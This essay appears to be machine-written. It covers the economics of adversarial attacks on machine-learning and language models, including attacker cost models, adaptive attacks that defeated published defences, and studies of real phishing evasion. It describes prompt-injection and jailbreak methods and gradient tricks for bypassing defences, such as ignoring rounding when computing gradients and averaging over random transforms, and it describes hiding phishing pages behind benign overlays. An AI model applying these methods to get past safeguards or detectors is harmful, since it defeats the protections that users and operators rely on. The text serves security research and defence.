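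Suppose the company hardens the assistant against handwritten injections and cuts their success rate to 5 per cent. One attempt is then worth 0.05 × $10,000 − $50 = $450, so the attacker switches to the optimised attack. Their expected gain has fallen by $950, but the company's chance of losing the invoice has risen from 40 to 90 per cent. The company is still better off if the optimised attack's higher cost deters enough attackers from switching. With nine attackers a year, each trying once, it used to suffer an average of 3.6 successful attacks. That average falls to 3.0 if three attackers switch and the other six keep using handwritten injections, but rises to 3.85 if four switch.

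The argument so far assumes that each attacker gets one try. If retries are unlimited and independent, the cheap attack, which succeeds 5 per cent of the time after hardening, needs 20 tries on average, so each success costs $1,000 and leaves a profit of $9,000. Repeating the optimised attack until it worked would cost about $6,667 per success, so the cheap attack is again more profitable. Hardening has raised its cost per success by only $875, from $125 to $1,000.

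A limit on retries changes this. If the attacker stops after the first success, the expected gain from up to k handcrafted tries is $9,000 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ), which is about $2,715 for seven tries and $3,029 for eight. A single optimised attempt is therefore the better choice if the company blocks the sender after seven tries, but not if it allows eight. Raising the cost of each try also works. If the risk of getting caught brought the full cost to $500 per try, the expected gain from the 5 per cent attack would be zero, however often the attacker repeated it.

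In practice, retries are rarely independent. A filter that recognises a piece of text will block it every time, but a chatbot that picks its words partly at random may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

### From the attacker's costs to the defender's

Machine-learning researchers usually describe an attacker by their goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to also include the costs to attackers and defenders. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27 per cent did not mention economics. Another 57 per cent tried to measure the cost of an attack or a defence, but often left out human time and expertise.

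Their procedure for a company considering a particular attack has three steps:

1. Compare what the attacker would gain with what the attack would cost them. This gives a rough likelihood.
2. Simulate the attack and estimate the damage. Likelihood and damage together give the risk.
3. Compare the risk with the full cost of a countermeasure, including building it, running it and any loss of performance.

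The usual advice was to build a defence if a simulated attack had a serious effect. A company that also considers how likely an attack is could reasonably decide not to defend against one that was devastating in simulation, if nobody is likely to carry it out.

The first step is the hardest. Researchers often measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it sends, but Apruzzese and colleagues concluded from a contest in evading phishing detectors that query counts can leave out weeks of skilled work. They suggest estimating how long the attack's code took to write, for instance from its dated record of changes, and admit that this is imperfect. The estimate also has to cover the gains and costs the attacker perceives, because an attacker who overrates the company's defences may never try the $50 email.

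The second step requires separate figures because the attacker's gain can differ from the company's loss. The thief in the example gets $10,000. The company might recover the money from its bank, or it might lose far more through investigations and customers leaving.

Apruzzese and colleagues call it appropriate for researchers to study attackers who know everything about a model. They say only that testing is expensive and that companies can reasonably start with common threats.

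### Attackers who avoid work

Some evidence about how attackers respond to costs comes from outside AI. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that attackers dislike effort. Writing a reliable exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, takes a lot of work, but keeping an existing one going takes very little. Attackers therefore keep using the old exploit until so many victims have patched their machines that it no longer earns enough. Security standards commonly assume instead that attackers will eventually exploit whatever they can, and so tell companies to fix every severe vulnerability.

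In their model, the best time to introduce a new exploit is

T = (1/δ) × log[C/r − ΔN × δ/(λ + δ)]

where C is the cost of developing the exploit, r is the income from each machine, ΔN is the number of extra machines the exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A higher development cost makes the attacker wait longer, and a larger number of new victims makes them act sooner. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no new machines, so there is little reason to pay for it. The all-powerful attacker of the security standards is the special case in which new exploits cost nothing.

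Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records from Symantec's security software, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of their 2.3 million observations paired an attack with a later one on similar machines. In most pairs, both attacks targeted the same vulnerability. Attackers rarely used two different exploits against one version of a program, although the pattern was unclear for server software. Internet Explorer 7 was only an apparent exception. The researchers compared the code of its two exploits and found that the second was the first one rearranged, with different variable names, so it had taken almost no effort to make. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent of pairs used the same exploit.

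This pattern fits an attacker who avoids work, but it doesn't prove that attackers think this way. Allodi and colleagues point out that the same pattern could arise if few people had the skill to write exploits, or if attackers had trouble finding suppliers. Their data, collected in 2013, covers mass attacks on ordinary software. The model doesn't cover groups that pick a few valuable targets, study them and build attacks to fit. It also doesn't cover criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards, a group that quickly updates its small stock of methods.

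Old attacks on AI products, such as the image trick that still worked on products NVIDIA tested, should last for the same reason. But unlike a desktop software vendor, the owner of a hosted AI service can fix it for every customer in a day, which immediately ends the income from an old attack. Quick fixes also shorten the life of any new attack, so it isn't clear whether they push attackers towards new methods or discourage them.

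### Attacks have to pay on average

Most internet users reuse passwords, and many ignore security warnings and put off updates, yet few have an account stolen in any given year. Florêncio and Herley (2013) set out to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* An attacker who goes after a million people can't look for each person's weakest link, and has to choose one method and accept its average result. The common saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest link may be true when one attacker studies one victim.

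Suppose 1 per cent of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account for every million people they try. If that account contains $100 and 100 attackers try this, they all reach the same account, and each can expect to make $1. Searching for the dog's name of each of a million people costs more than that, so the attack loses money.

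Under these conditions, people with very weak passwords are safe because most other people have slightly stronger ones, which makes the campaign unprofitable. Banks also help by reversing fraudulent transfers. Guessing dogs' names would be profitable if the attacker could tell in advance who had used one as a password, but they only find out by trying.

Herley developed this point in a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Suppose one potential victim in 10,000 would be profitable, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to be profitable. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest, and signs that strong are hard to find. Herley therefore separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, from attacks that need work on each victim. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks,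 but defenders can neglect non-scalable attacks whose profitable victims are rare and hard to recognise, or whose results are hard to turn into money.

In these terms, a white-text injection that works on any inbox connected to a popular assistant is scalable. A layered injection like the one NVIDIA's Greshake wrote takes a lot of work on one product, but its author could then send it to every customer whose copy had the same defences.

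An optimised attack can scale in the same way, which weakens the argument that attackers will avoid it. In the invented example, the attacker spent $6,000 on one company. Suppose the same input also works on a second company that uses the same assistant, and sending it again costs almost nothing. The attacker can then expect 2 × $9,000 − $6,000 = $12,000 from the two companies, compared with $7,900 from two handcrafted attempts. The handcrafted attack was more profitable only when the attacker had to recover the whole cost of the search from one victim. How often an optimised attack is more profitable depends on how well the input carries over from one customer's setup to another, and how long it works before the developer blocks it.

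### The price of a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, apply the argument to robust models, which attackers cannot easily force into errors. They write that training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model, and that the result is usually less accurate on normal inputs. The lower accuracy affects everyday use, while the protection matters only when someone attacks. They conclude that most companies should avoid robust models for now and reduce the risk in other ways.

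They support this with a simple calculation. Take a model that classifies inputs, such as a fraud detector:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy that the company gives up by switching to a robust model.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on any other input. The expected cost of errors per prediction is then

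ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: (1 − A + z) × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

The company breaks even when these are equal. The term cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

cₐpA = z × [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

The left side of the first of these two lines is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its lower accuracy costs. (The simplified equation printed in the paper omits a z from one term, but the paper's numerical example agrees with this result.)

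Raff and colleagues consider a model with 95 per cent accuracy, attacks making up 1 per cent of inputs, and equal costs for both kinds of error. The most accuracy a robust model can give up is then z = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, so it must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. In 10,000 predictions, the ordinary model makes 495 ordinary errors and gets all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05 per cent accuracy makes the same number.

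Raff and colleagues acknowledge that assuming all errors cost the same is often unrealistic. A bank that wrongly approves an honest applicant may get its money back, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an error caused by an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, z = 0.95/1.99, or about 0.48, so the robust model could lose 48 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. No company would want a fraud detector that was right 47 per cent of the time, but the example shows how much the recommendation depends on the relative costs of the errors.

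It depends just as much on the share of attacks. With 95 per cent accuracy, the largest acceptable loss in percentage points is:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal error costs | Attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 47.7 |

These figures leave out the cost of training. In another invented example, each error of either kind costs $1, attacks are 1 per cent of inputs, and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy. Per prediction, the model saves $0.0095 on attacks and loses $0.005 through lower accuracy, a net saving of $0.0045. If it cost an extra $100,000 to train, the company would need about 22 million predictions to recover that, and new versions of the model might add to the cost long before then.

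### Four kinds of threat

Raff and colleagues then ask which attacks an average company should expect. They consider three types: evasion, poisoning of the training data, and inversion and theft, which covers extracting training data from a model and copying the model itself. They judge each type for attackers with little, partial or full knowledge of the system:

| Attack | Little knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
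|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

A realistic attack has a reasonable chance of success, and a robust model would help against it. For a solvable attack, companies already have a good remedy that does not require a robust model. One such remedy is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that outputs reveal little about any one person in the data. An unrealistic attack is unlikely unless the company has been negligent. An impractical attack would work, but getting the necessary information would cost the attacker too much.

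Raff and colleagues call full-knowledge attacks impractical largely because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could edit the medical record more easily than alter the pixels of a scan to fool a model. They call evasion realistic but still expect it to be difficult, citing tests in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent with full knowledge.

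The recommended defense against realistic attacks is to make the model harder to reach or less useful to fool. A company can require a credit card before accepting queries, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that attacks prepared against the old version stop working. These measures make attacks more difficult or expensive without making the model less accurate, though they can inconvenience honest users.

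The full-knowledge column fits some products badly. Raff and colleagues define full knowledge as knowing everything about the model and having a copy of its training data, which would be expensive to get. But a gradient-based attack needs only the weights, which anyone can download for free if the product is built on an open model. In a similar case that they describe, researchers took apart Cylance's antivirus product, which ran on customers' computers, and found strings of text that made its model accept malicious files. Raff and colleagues say robust methods were among the few workable remedies in that case.

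Applying the argument to chatbots and assistants is even harder. Raff and colleagues focus on attacks that an algorithm constructs, and they excluded cases that relied only on human effort from their review. Handwritten jailbreaks and injections also attack the model, and red teams report that they often work. A company that accepts every step of the argument might therefore still want a model that resists handwritten prompts, but it could put off paying for resistance to optimised ones.

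### Attack rates, adaptation and motives

The share of attacks, p, largely decides whether a robust model is worth the accuracy it loses, but Raff and colleagues did not measure p. They say the values in their table are "inferred by the scenario and our judgment", and give them in words such as "low" and "medium". Two experts could easily choose values of p that differ tenfold. In the calculation above, when attack errors cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones, moving p from 0.1 to 1 per cent raises the acceptable loss of accuracy from about 9 points to 48.

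A company can estimate how common attacks are by having reviewers check a random sample of its model's predictions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If they examine 3,000 and find no attacks, the company can be 95 per cent confident that attacks made up less than about 0.1 per cent of inputs over the period sampled. This works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack. An input made to look harmless to people might deceive both them and the model.

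The rate can also change in response to the defence. In the invoice example, an audit before the hardening would have found no optimised attacks, because the $50 email earned more. Optimised attacks would have appeared once the company fixed that weakness. A low rate today may therefore show only that attackers still have an easier option. Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest route, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. The shift would come sooner if the price of optimised attacks fell. In the example, a price below $5,050 would make the optimised attack the better single attempt even before any hardening.

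The economic models also fit some attackers better than others. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who act out of curiosity, revenge or a wish for fame, or who want one particular victim. Allodi and colleagues allow an attacker's income to include admiration on hacker forums, but that is hard to quantify. Someone who enjoys writing jailbreaks may not see the hours as a drawback, and might choose a method for the challenge.

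A government that wants one particular document may value it far above any market price. If the prize in the example were worth $1 million to the attacker, a single handcrafted attempt would have an expected gain of $399,950 and an optimised one $894,000. The optimised attack's $6,000 cost would hardly matter, and the attacker could afford to use both methods. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other high-reward targets, and for companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They advise these organisations to list the plausible attacks on each model they use and make the most exposed models robust.

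## The argument for studying the strongest possible attack

A bank or government supplier that pays for a robust model needs some way to find out whether the model really is robust. Testing it with the attacks that criminals use today would show only how it copes with those attacks. A group of researchers that includes Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Anish Athalye and Milad Nasr wants tests to use the strongest attack anyone can devise. Their case runs roughly as follows:

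1. A defence is only as good as its performance against an attacker who knows how it works.
2. Tests with weaker attacks make defences look better than they are.
3. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.
4. Research therefore has to cover attacks that nobody is using yet.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. They measure a defence by how well it withstands an attacker who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing. Their adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences for language models, most of which had been reported to stop almost every attack. They want researchers to find such weaknesses before real adversaries do.

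Carlini co-wrote most of the papers that make this case, so they are not independent opinions. But they rest largely on experiments, which other researchers can check.

### Defences that hid the gradient

The best-known of these experiments concerns image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that each defence could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, but the inputs that fooled the model still existed.

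For example, the simplified mail filter from earlier computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and blocks any message that scores above zero. Suppose the company starts rounding both features to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change in either feature now usually leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it makes no progress. The company could truthfully report that a standard gradient-based attack had failed.

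An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, which gives (3, −2) as before, and apply it when checking the result. Starting from (0.60, 0.30), a step of 0.03 in each feature gives (0.57, 0.33), which rounds back to the original values and still scores 0.2. A second step gives (0.54, 0.36), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4) and scores −0.3, so the message passes.

Athalye and colleagues used a general form of this trick on defences whose gradients were missing or wrong. One was Buckman and colleagues' thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original tests, a model with this encoding classified 50 per cent of images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues' attack, with the same limit on pixel changes, reduced that to zero.

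Other defences relied on randomness. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one version was of little use against the next. The strongest attack they tested left the classifier with 32.8 per cent accuracy, and they dismissed an attack covering many more versions as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of versions at each step, which reduced accuracy to zero.

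A third group of defenses cleaned up each image through a long series of calculations, and the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control as it passed back through them. An approximation got around this problem too.

Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent. Their attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, worked only 45 per cent of the time. The other two defences performed as claimed. Both used adversarial training, or training a model on attacks against it.

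Buckman and colleagues had also combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent, while a model with adversarial training alone kept 47 per cent. The encoding had made the model easier to attack, because it weakened the attacks used in training and the model never learned to resist stronger ones.

In the original results, images built to fool a different model reduced the encoded model's accuracy to 67 per cent, which was lower than a direct attack with full access achieved. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can and should never do worse. When they do, the likely explanation is that the gradient is hidden.

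The study covered every defence at the conference that met its conditions, so cherry-picking can't explain these results. It shows that researchers' tests were unreliable, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside a laboratory would attack an image classifier in this way.

Defences continued to fail even after researchers became more aware of the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 more published defences, although their designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all 13. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence from a leading security conference. The defenders' own attack had strangely made the model more accurate. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and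 accuracy fell from 92 to 5 per cent.

Language models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), disguised requests succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, while TAP, an attack that adapts to the model's answers, succeeded about 5 per cent of the time against Fable 5.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

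Long before machine learning, security engineers assumed that an attacker would know how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers, one of which was that an army should lose nothing if the enemy captured the system. Only the key had to stay secret, and it had to be short enough to remember and easy to change. An army can replace a lost key in minutes, but if its security depends on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system once the enemy learns that design.

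*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to models. It allows a defence to depend on a secret that its owner can easily replace and that an attacker can't work out by sending queries. A random number drawn afresh for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed set of numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

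A large model's weights are a poor secret by this standard. Replacing them means training the model again, and providers can reveal useful clues about a closed model by accident, as Google did through its fine-tuning service. Even so, Athalye and colleagues allow tests that withhold the weights, as long as the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can send it queries.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for design and does not predict what attackers will know. The outsider who emails the company in the earlier example probably doesn't know how its mail filter works, and neither will most other senders. But the company may not notice when someone finds out, perhaps from a former engineer or by buying the same filter. If the filter works only while its design is secret, it could then fail for every customer at once. The principle would still hold if a survey found that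 nearly all attackers lacked this knowledge, and it is not evidence that well-informed attackers are common.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers had to settle on a method first, a defender could collect examples of it and train a model to catch them. But a company that releases a product has usually moved first, so attackers can study the product and change their methods. The owner of a hosted service can then respond, so the game has more than one round.

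Waiting for the first real attack is too late if a defence takes longer to build than attackers take to switch to new attacks. Attackers may be slow to switch. The Symantec records discussed earlier suggest that many keep using an old exploit for years, which would give defenders time to wait. But defences also take a long time to develop. Carlini said in the talk that about 9,000 papers over ten years had produced very limited progress against attacks that make small changes to images. On one standard test, the best defences had barely improved in four years.

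### Three uses of a gradient-based attack

Researchers compute gradients for three different purposes, and only one of them depends directly on what criminals do.

A laboratory attack can serve as a forecast of future attacks. Fabian and Crisp's hypothetical case of an altered photograph on a celebrity website is one such forecast. If investigators reviewed years of incidents and never found an attacker who had computed a gradient, that would count heavily against the forecast.

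Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the difference. An attack that follows the gradient searches for failures directly. If a determined adversary can't make the system fail, bad luck probably won't either. In the talk, Carlini discussed a well-known image of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole after a change too small to see. He called it "not a real threat", because nobody would want to cause that error, but he thought it showed a basic weakness in machine-learning models.

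A failed attack does not prove that a system is robust, since a better attack may exist. Carlini and colleagues would prefer a mathematical proof where one is available. Zico Kolter, who worked on GCG with Carlini and Nasr, did early work on networks designed to allow such proofs. But the proofs generally cover only a chosen set of inputs, and the best defences without proofs often appear far more robust.

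**Producing training examples.** In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change within a set limit, and L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. For each batch of images, the program uses gradients to find changes that raise the loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats both steps on the next batch. The attack has to be part of the training loop because the model's weak points move as its weights change. Nasr and colleagues found that training language models on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones.

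A gradient can be a good measuring tool or source of training examples, even if no criminal ever computes one. Evidence about what criminals do still affects how much a company should give up for these benefits. Carlini and colleagues accept, as Raff and colleagues do, that defending against rare attacks with minor consequences may not justify any loss of accuracy.

The strongest attack also doesn't have to use gradients. It usually does for image classifiers, and Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 starting with gradient-based attacks. For language models, Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks unreliable and report that skilled people often do better than any algorithm. They advise companies to keep using human red teams and to tell them exactly how the defences work. In practice, this is close to what Microsoft's red team recommends, except that Microsoft wants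 testers to start with whatever is likely and easy, while Nasr and colleagues won't call a defence robust until someone has tried hard to break it and failed.

### Toy problems and real systems

Some of the sharpest criticism of this research comes from people who do it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, one of the first to study adversarial examples, wrote that most papers on defences dealt with "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. These papers usually assumed that an attacker could change an image only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues contrasted this with someone who illegally streams a boxing match and has to get past a filter that recognises the broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, because viewers will accept a worse picture when the match is free. Evtimov and colleagues added that many real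 attackers can't make the small, precise changes that researchers study.

Carlini and colleagues conceded that the rule was "highly limited", but defended it as a minimum requirement. A model that fails when an attacker can make only tiny changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker can do more. This argument holds for the pirate, who controls every pixel of the stream and so can make tiny changes. It is less convincing for someone who puts a sticker on a traffic light, because they can't control how the camera will see it. NVIDIA's patches had the same problem.

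In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a 2021 talk, Carlini asked whether published attacks had a new idea, a real system as their target and a realistic threat model, and found that well-known ones fell short. He proposed content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as better subjects, partly because real systems would expose the limits of researchers' tools. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) asked who the adversary was supposed to be in some existing work. He wanted more work on attacking and defending practical systems, where he thought researchers still had a chance of success.

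Practitioners made similar complaints. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a talk about red teaming at Microsoft, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on attacks and defences in six years. Yet access controls and permissions were still the most important protection for the systems his team tested. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly says that a decade of robustness research had yet to show much practical effect.

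In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) blame the standard threat model, which they trace to Athalye and colleagues. They argue that reviewers accept attacks with implausible assumptions but expect defences to be nearly perfect. Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. A doctor or nurse requests extra records to disguise the one they want. The attack assumes that this person has the detection model and knows at least 30 per cent of the hospital's access log.

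In the data used to test the attack, an average week's log contained about 82,500 requests, so 30 per cent of it is nearly 25,000 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. The doctor would have to infer the rest correctly, and the study did not test the effect of wrong guesses. Someone in the hospital's IT department might have the full log and the model, but could probably bypass the detector.

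Eykholt and colleagues also point out that attackers have to study a system before they can fool its model, often by sending large numbers of odd queries. A company can watch for these queries and block the sender. Tests that give the attacker unlimited private access to the model leave out this defence.

Researchers who study worst-case attacks can accept much of this. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a study's purpose should determine its threat model, and that a spam filter whose model is private needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. If query monitoring is part of the defence, a fair test would include it and assume that the attacker knows about it. That attacker might spread queries over many accounts, or practise on a surrogate model where the company can't see the queries. An attack on an isolated model therefore can't show that the whole product is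 vulnerable, but a company needs to have tested its monitoring against attackers who know about it before claiming that the monitoring protects the product.

A more basic disagreement is over whether a model is more robust if attacking it takes more effort. Athalye and colleagues wrote that if an attack takes one second on one model and ten seconds on another, the second is no more robust. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to treating such models as equal. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article on request and another that does so only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a failure rate of 100 per cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues would instead measure how much computing an attack needs, much as security engineers estimate the work required to break a cipher. The defender would then aim to make attacks need more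 computing than realistic attackers could use, rather than to make them impossible.

Nasr and colleagues agree that the computing needed to break a defence can make it secure, but only if the amount is beyond current technology. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard makes sense for a general claim that a defence works. But a company facing the thief in the earlier example, who stood to gain $10,000, might reasonably be satisfied with a defence that cost $20,000 to break. Its security would then depend on the potential gain staying small and computing staying expensive.

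### Harder to define and harder to test

It is often unclear what would count as a robust language model. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) argues that problems in this field have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier is wrong if it labels a cat as guacamole, and a researcher can limit the attacker to small changes in pixel values. With a language model, no formula determines whether an answer is harmful, and an attacker can type anything.

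Researchers often have a second language model judge the answers, and it may count a harmless answer as a successful attack just because the tested model did not refuse. If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, the two may make the same mistakes, which would give the defence a nearly perfect score. Companies also change closed models without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test.

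Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be better at resisting typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. Whether typical or worst-case resistance matters more depends on the harm. A company might tolerate a chatbot that lets one insult in a thousand through, but not an assistant that lets one attacker in a thousand empty an account.

They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to find a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration on a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific work, they favour small, well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) takes a similar view, but acknowledges that success on a simplified problem can create a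 false sense of security, since real attackers target whole systems. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint about research on images in 2018.

Companies increasingly surround their models with filters and keep the details private. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users from harmful content. But they object that outsiders can no longer test the protection properly, so a weakness may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

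## What studies of real attackers found

To learn which methods attackers choose for themselves, researchers have examined phishing pages, surveyed practitioners and searched billions of web pages for hidden instructions. This work differs from red teaming, where testers follow instructions, and from worst-case research, which assumes an attacker instead of observing one. The studies mostly found simple methods, although several searched in ways that were more likely to find simple methods than elaborate ones.

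### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients rests partly on a study of phishing pages from July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searches for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned two and six results, respectively. They then turned to a security company whose commercial detector uses several image classifiers to judge whether a web page imitates a known brand. When the detector's score is unclear, a human analyst reviews the page.

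The researchers focused on the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. The detector had processed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The detector had been uncertain about the other pages they inspected for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data.

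Anyone with basic editing software could have made the changes in the 100 pages. Phishers altered the style of the company's name in 25 of them, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. Some left out the company's name (16) or the logo (13), used a different logo (12) or stretched the real one (11). A few disguised the words on the login form, for instance by writing "Passwrd". Some pages used several of these tricks. Phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

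The detector classified these pages with low confidence. A phishing page that it confidently classified as harmless would not have reached the analysts' queue, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks, whatever method produced them. Looking at screenshots is also a poor way to find changes that an algorithm has made too small to see.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the phishers used gradients, and that only asking the attacker would settle it. Their conclusion relies on the economic argument that a phisher who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to use a more expensive method. The phishers also had little feedback to guide a search. To learn whether a page had got through, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether the page appeared on its blocklist.

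### What a query count leaves out

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest held in August and September 2021. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors. Contestants had to change each page's code so that the page looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on every detector, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers ranked them by successful evasions and then by how few queries they had used. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions:

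| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used the fewest queries, a common measure in research on attacks. But the winners were two specialists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on day 42, the last day, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference in time, but two people over 42 days is 84 person-days, which is seven times the lone contestant's 12. These figures also measure calendar time, not effort. The winners submitted nothing until day 31, and there is no record of how much work they had done before then.

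The winners considered a model replication attack, which means sending a detector many queries to build a copy of it. They dropped the idea when they saw on the public leaderboard that a rival had used very few queries, and relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. They used 320 queries, enough for fewer than five rounds of testing all ten pages on all seven detectors, at 70 queries per round. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack, which used many queries but little human time.

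The contest's rules discouraged queries, so contestants used fewer of them and spent more of their own time. A phisher with unlimited queries might use more of them to save time. The contest therefore shows how attackers adapt to constraints, but doesn't show that they prefer to work by hand.

A year later the organisers held another contest, with eight detectors they had retrained on the earlier entries. In *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) describe how they first copied the 2021 winners by hiding encoded phishing content inside a harmless page, with a script to decode it in the victim's browser. This earned 20 of a possible 80 points.

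They then put the harmless page at the bottom, a blank white layer over it and the phishing page on top. A visitor would see only the phishing page, but the detectors would also read the harmless page's code. They tried ten different harmless sites and found that Pinterest's home page worked best. This version finished third, with 46 points. They used no algorithm, but trying ten templates and keeping the one with the best scores is a small search, so the line between handcrafted and optimised attacks is less clear in practice than in the definitions.

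### Facebook's defences and the published research

Most research on evading a spam filter assumes that the attacker faces one model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe what a spammer on Facebook actually has to get past:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also stops anyone from sending the system a rapid series of test messages.
2. The access layer checks whether the user obtained the account legitimately, to catch fake and stolen accounts.
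3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as posting too quickly.
4. The application layer examines the content itself. Most of the deep-learning models that researchers attack, such as nudity detectors, belong here.

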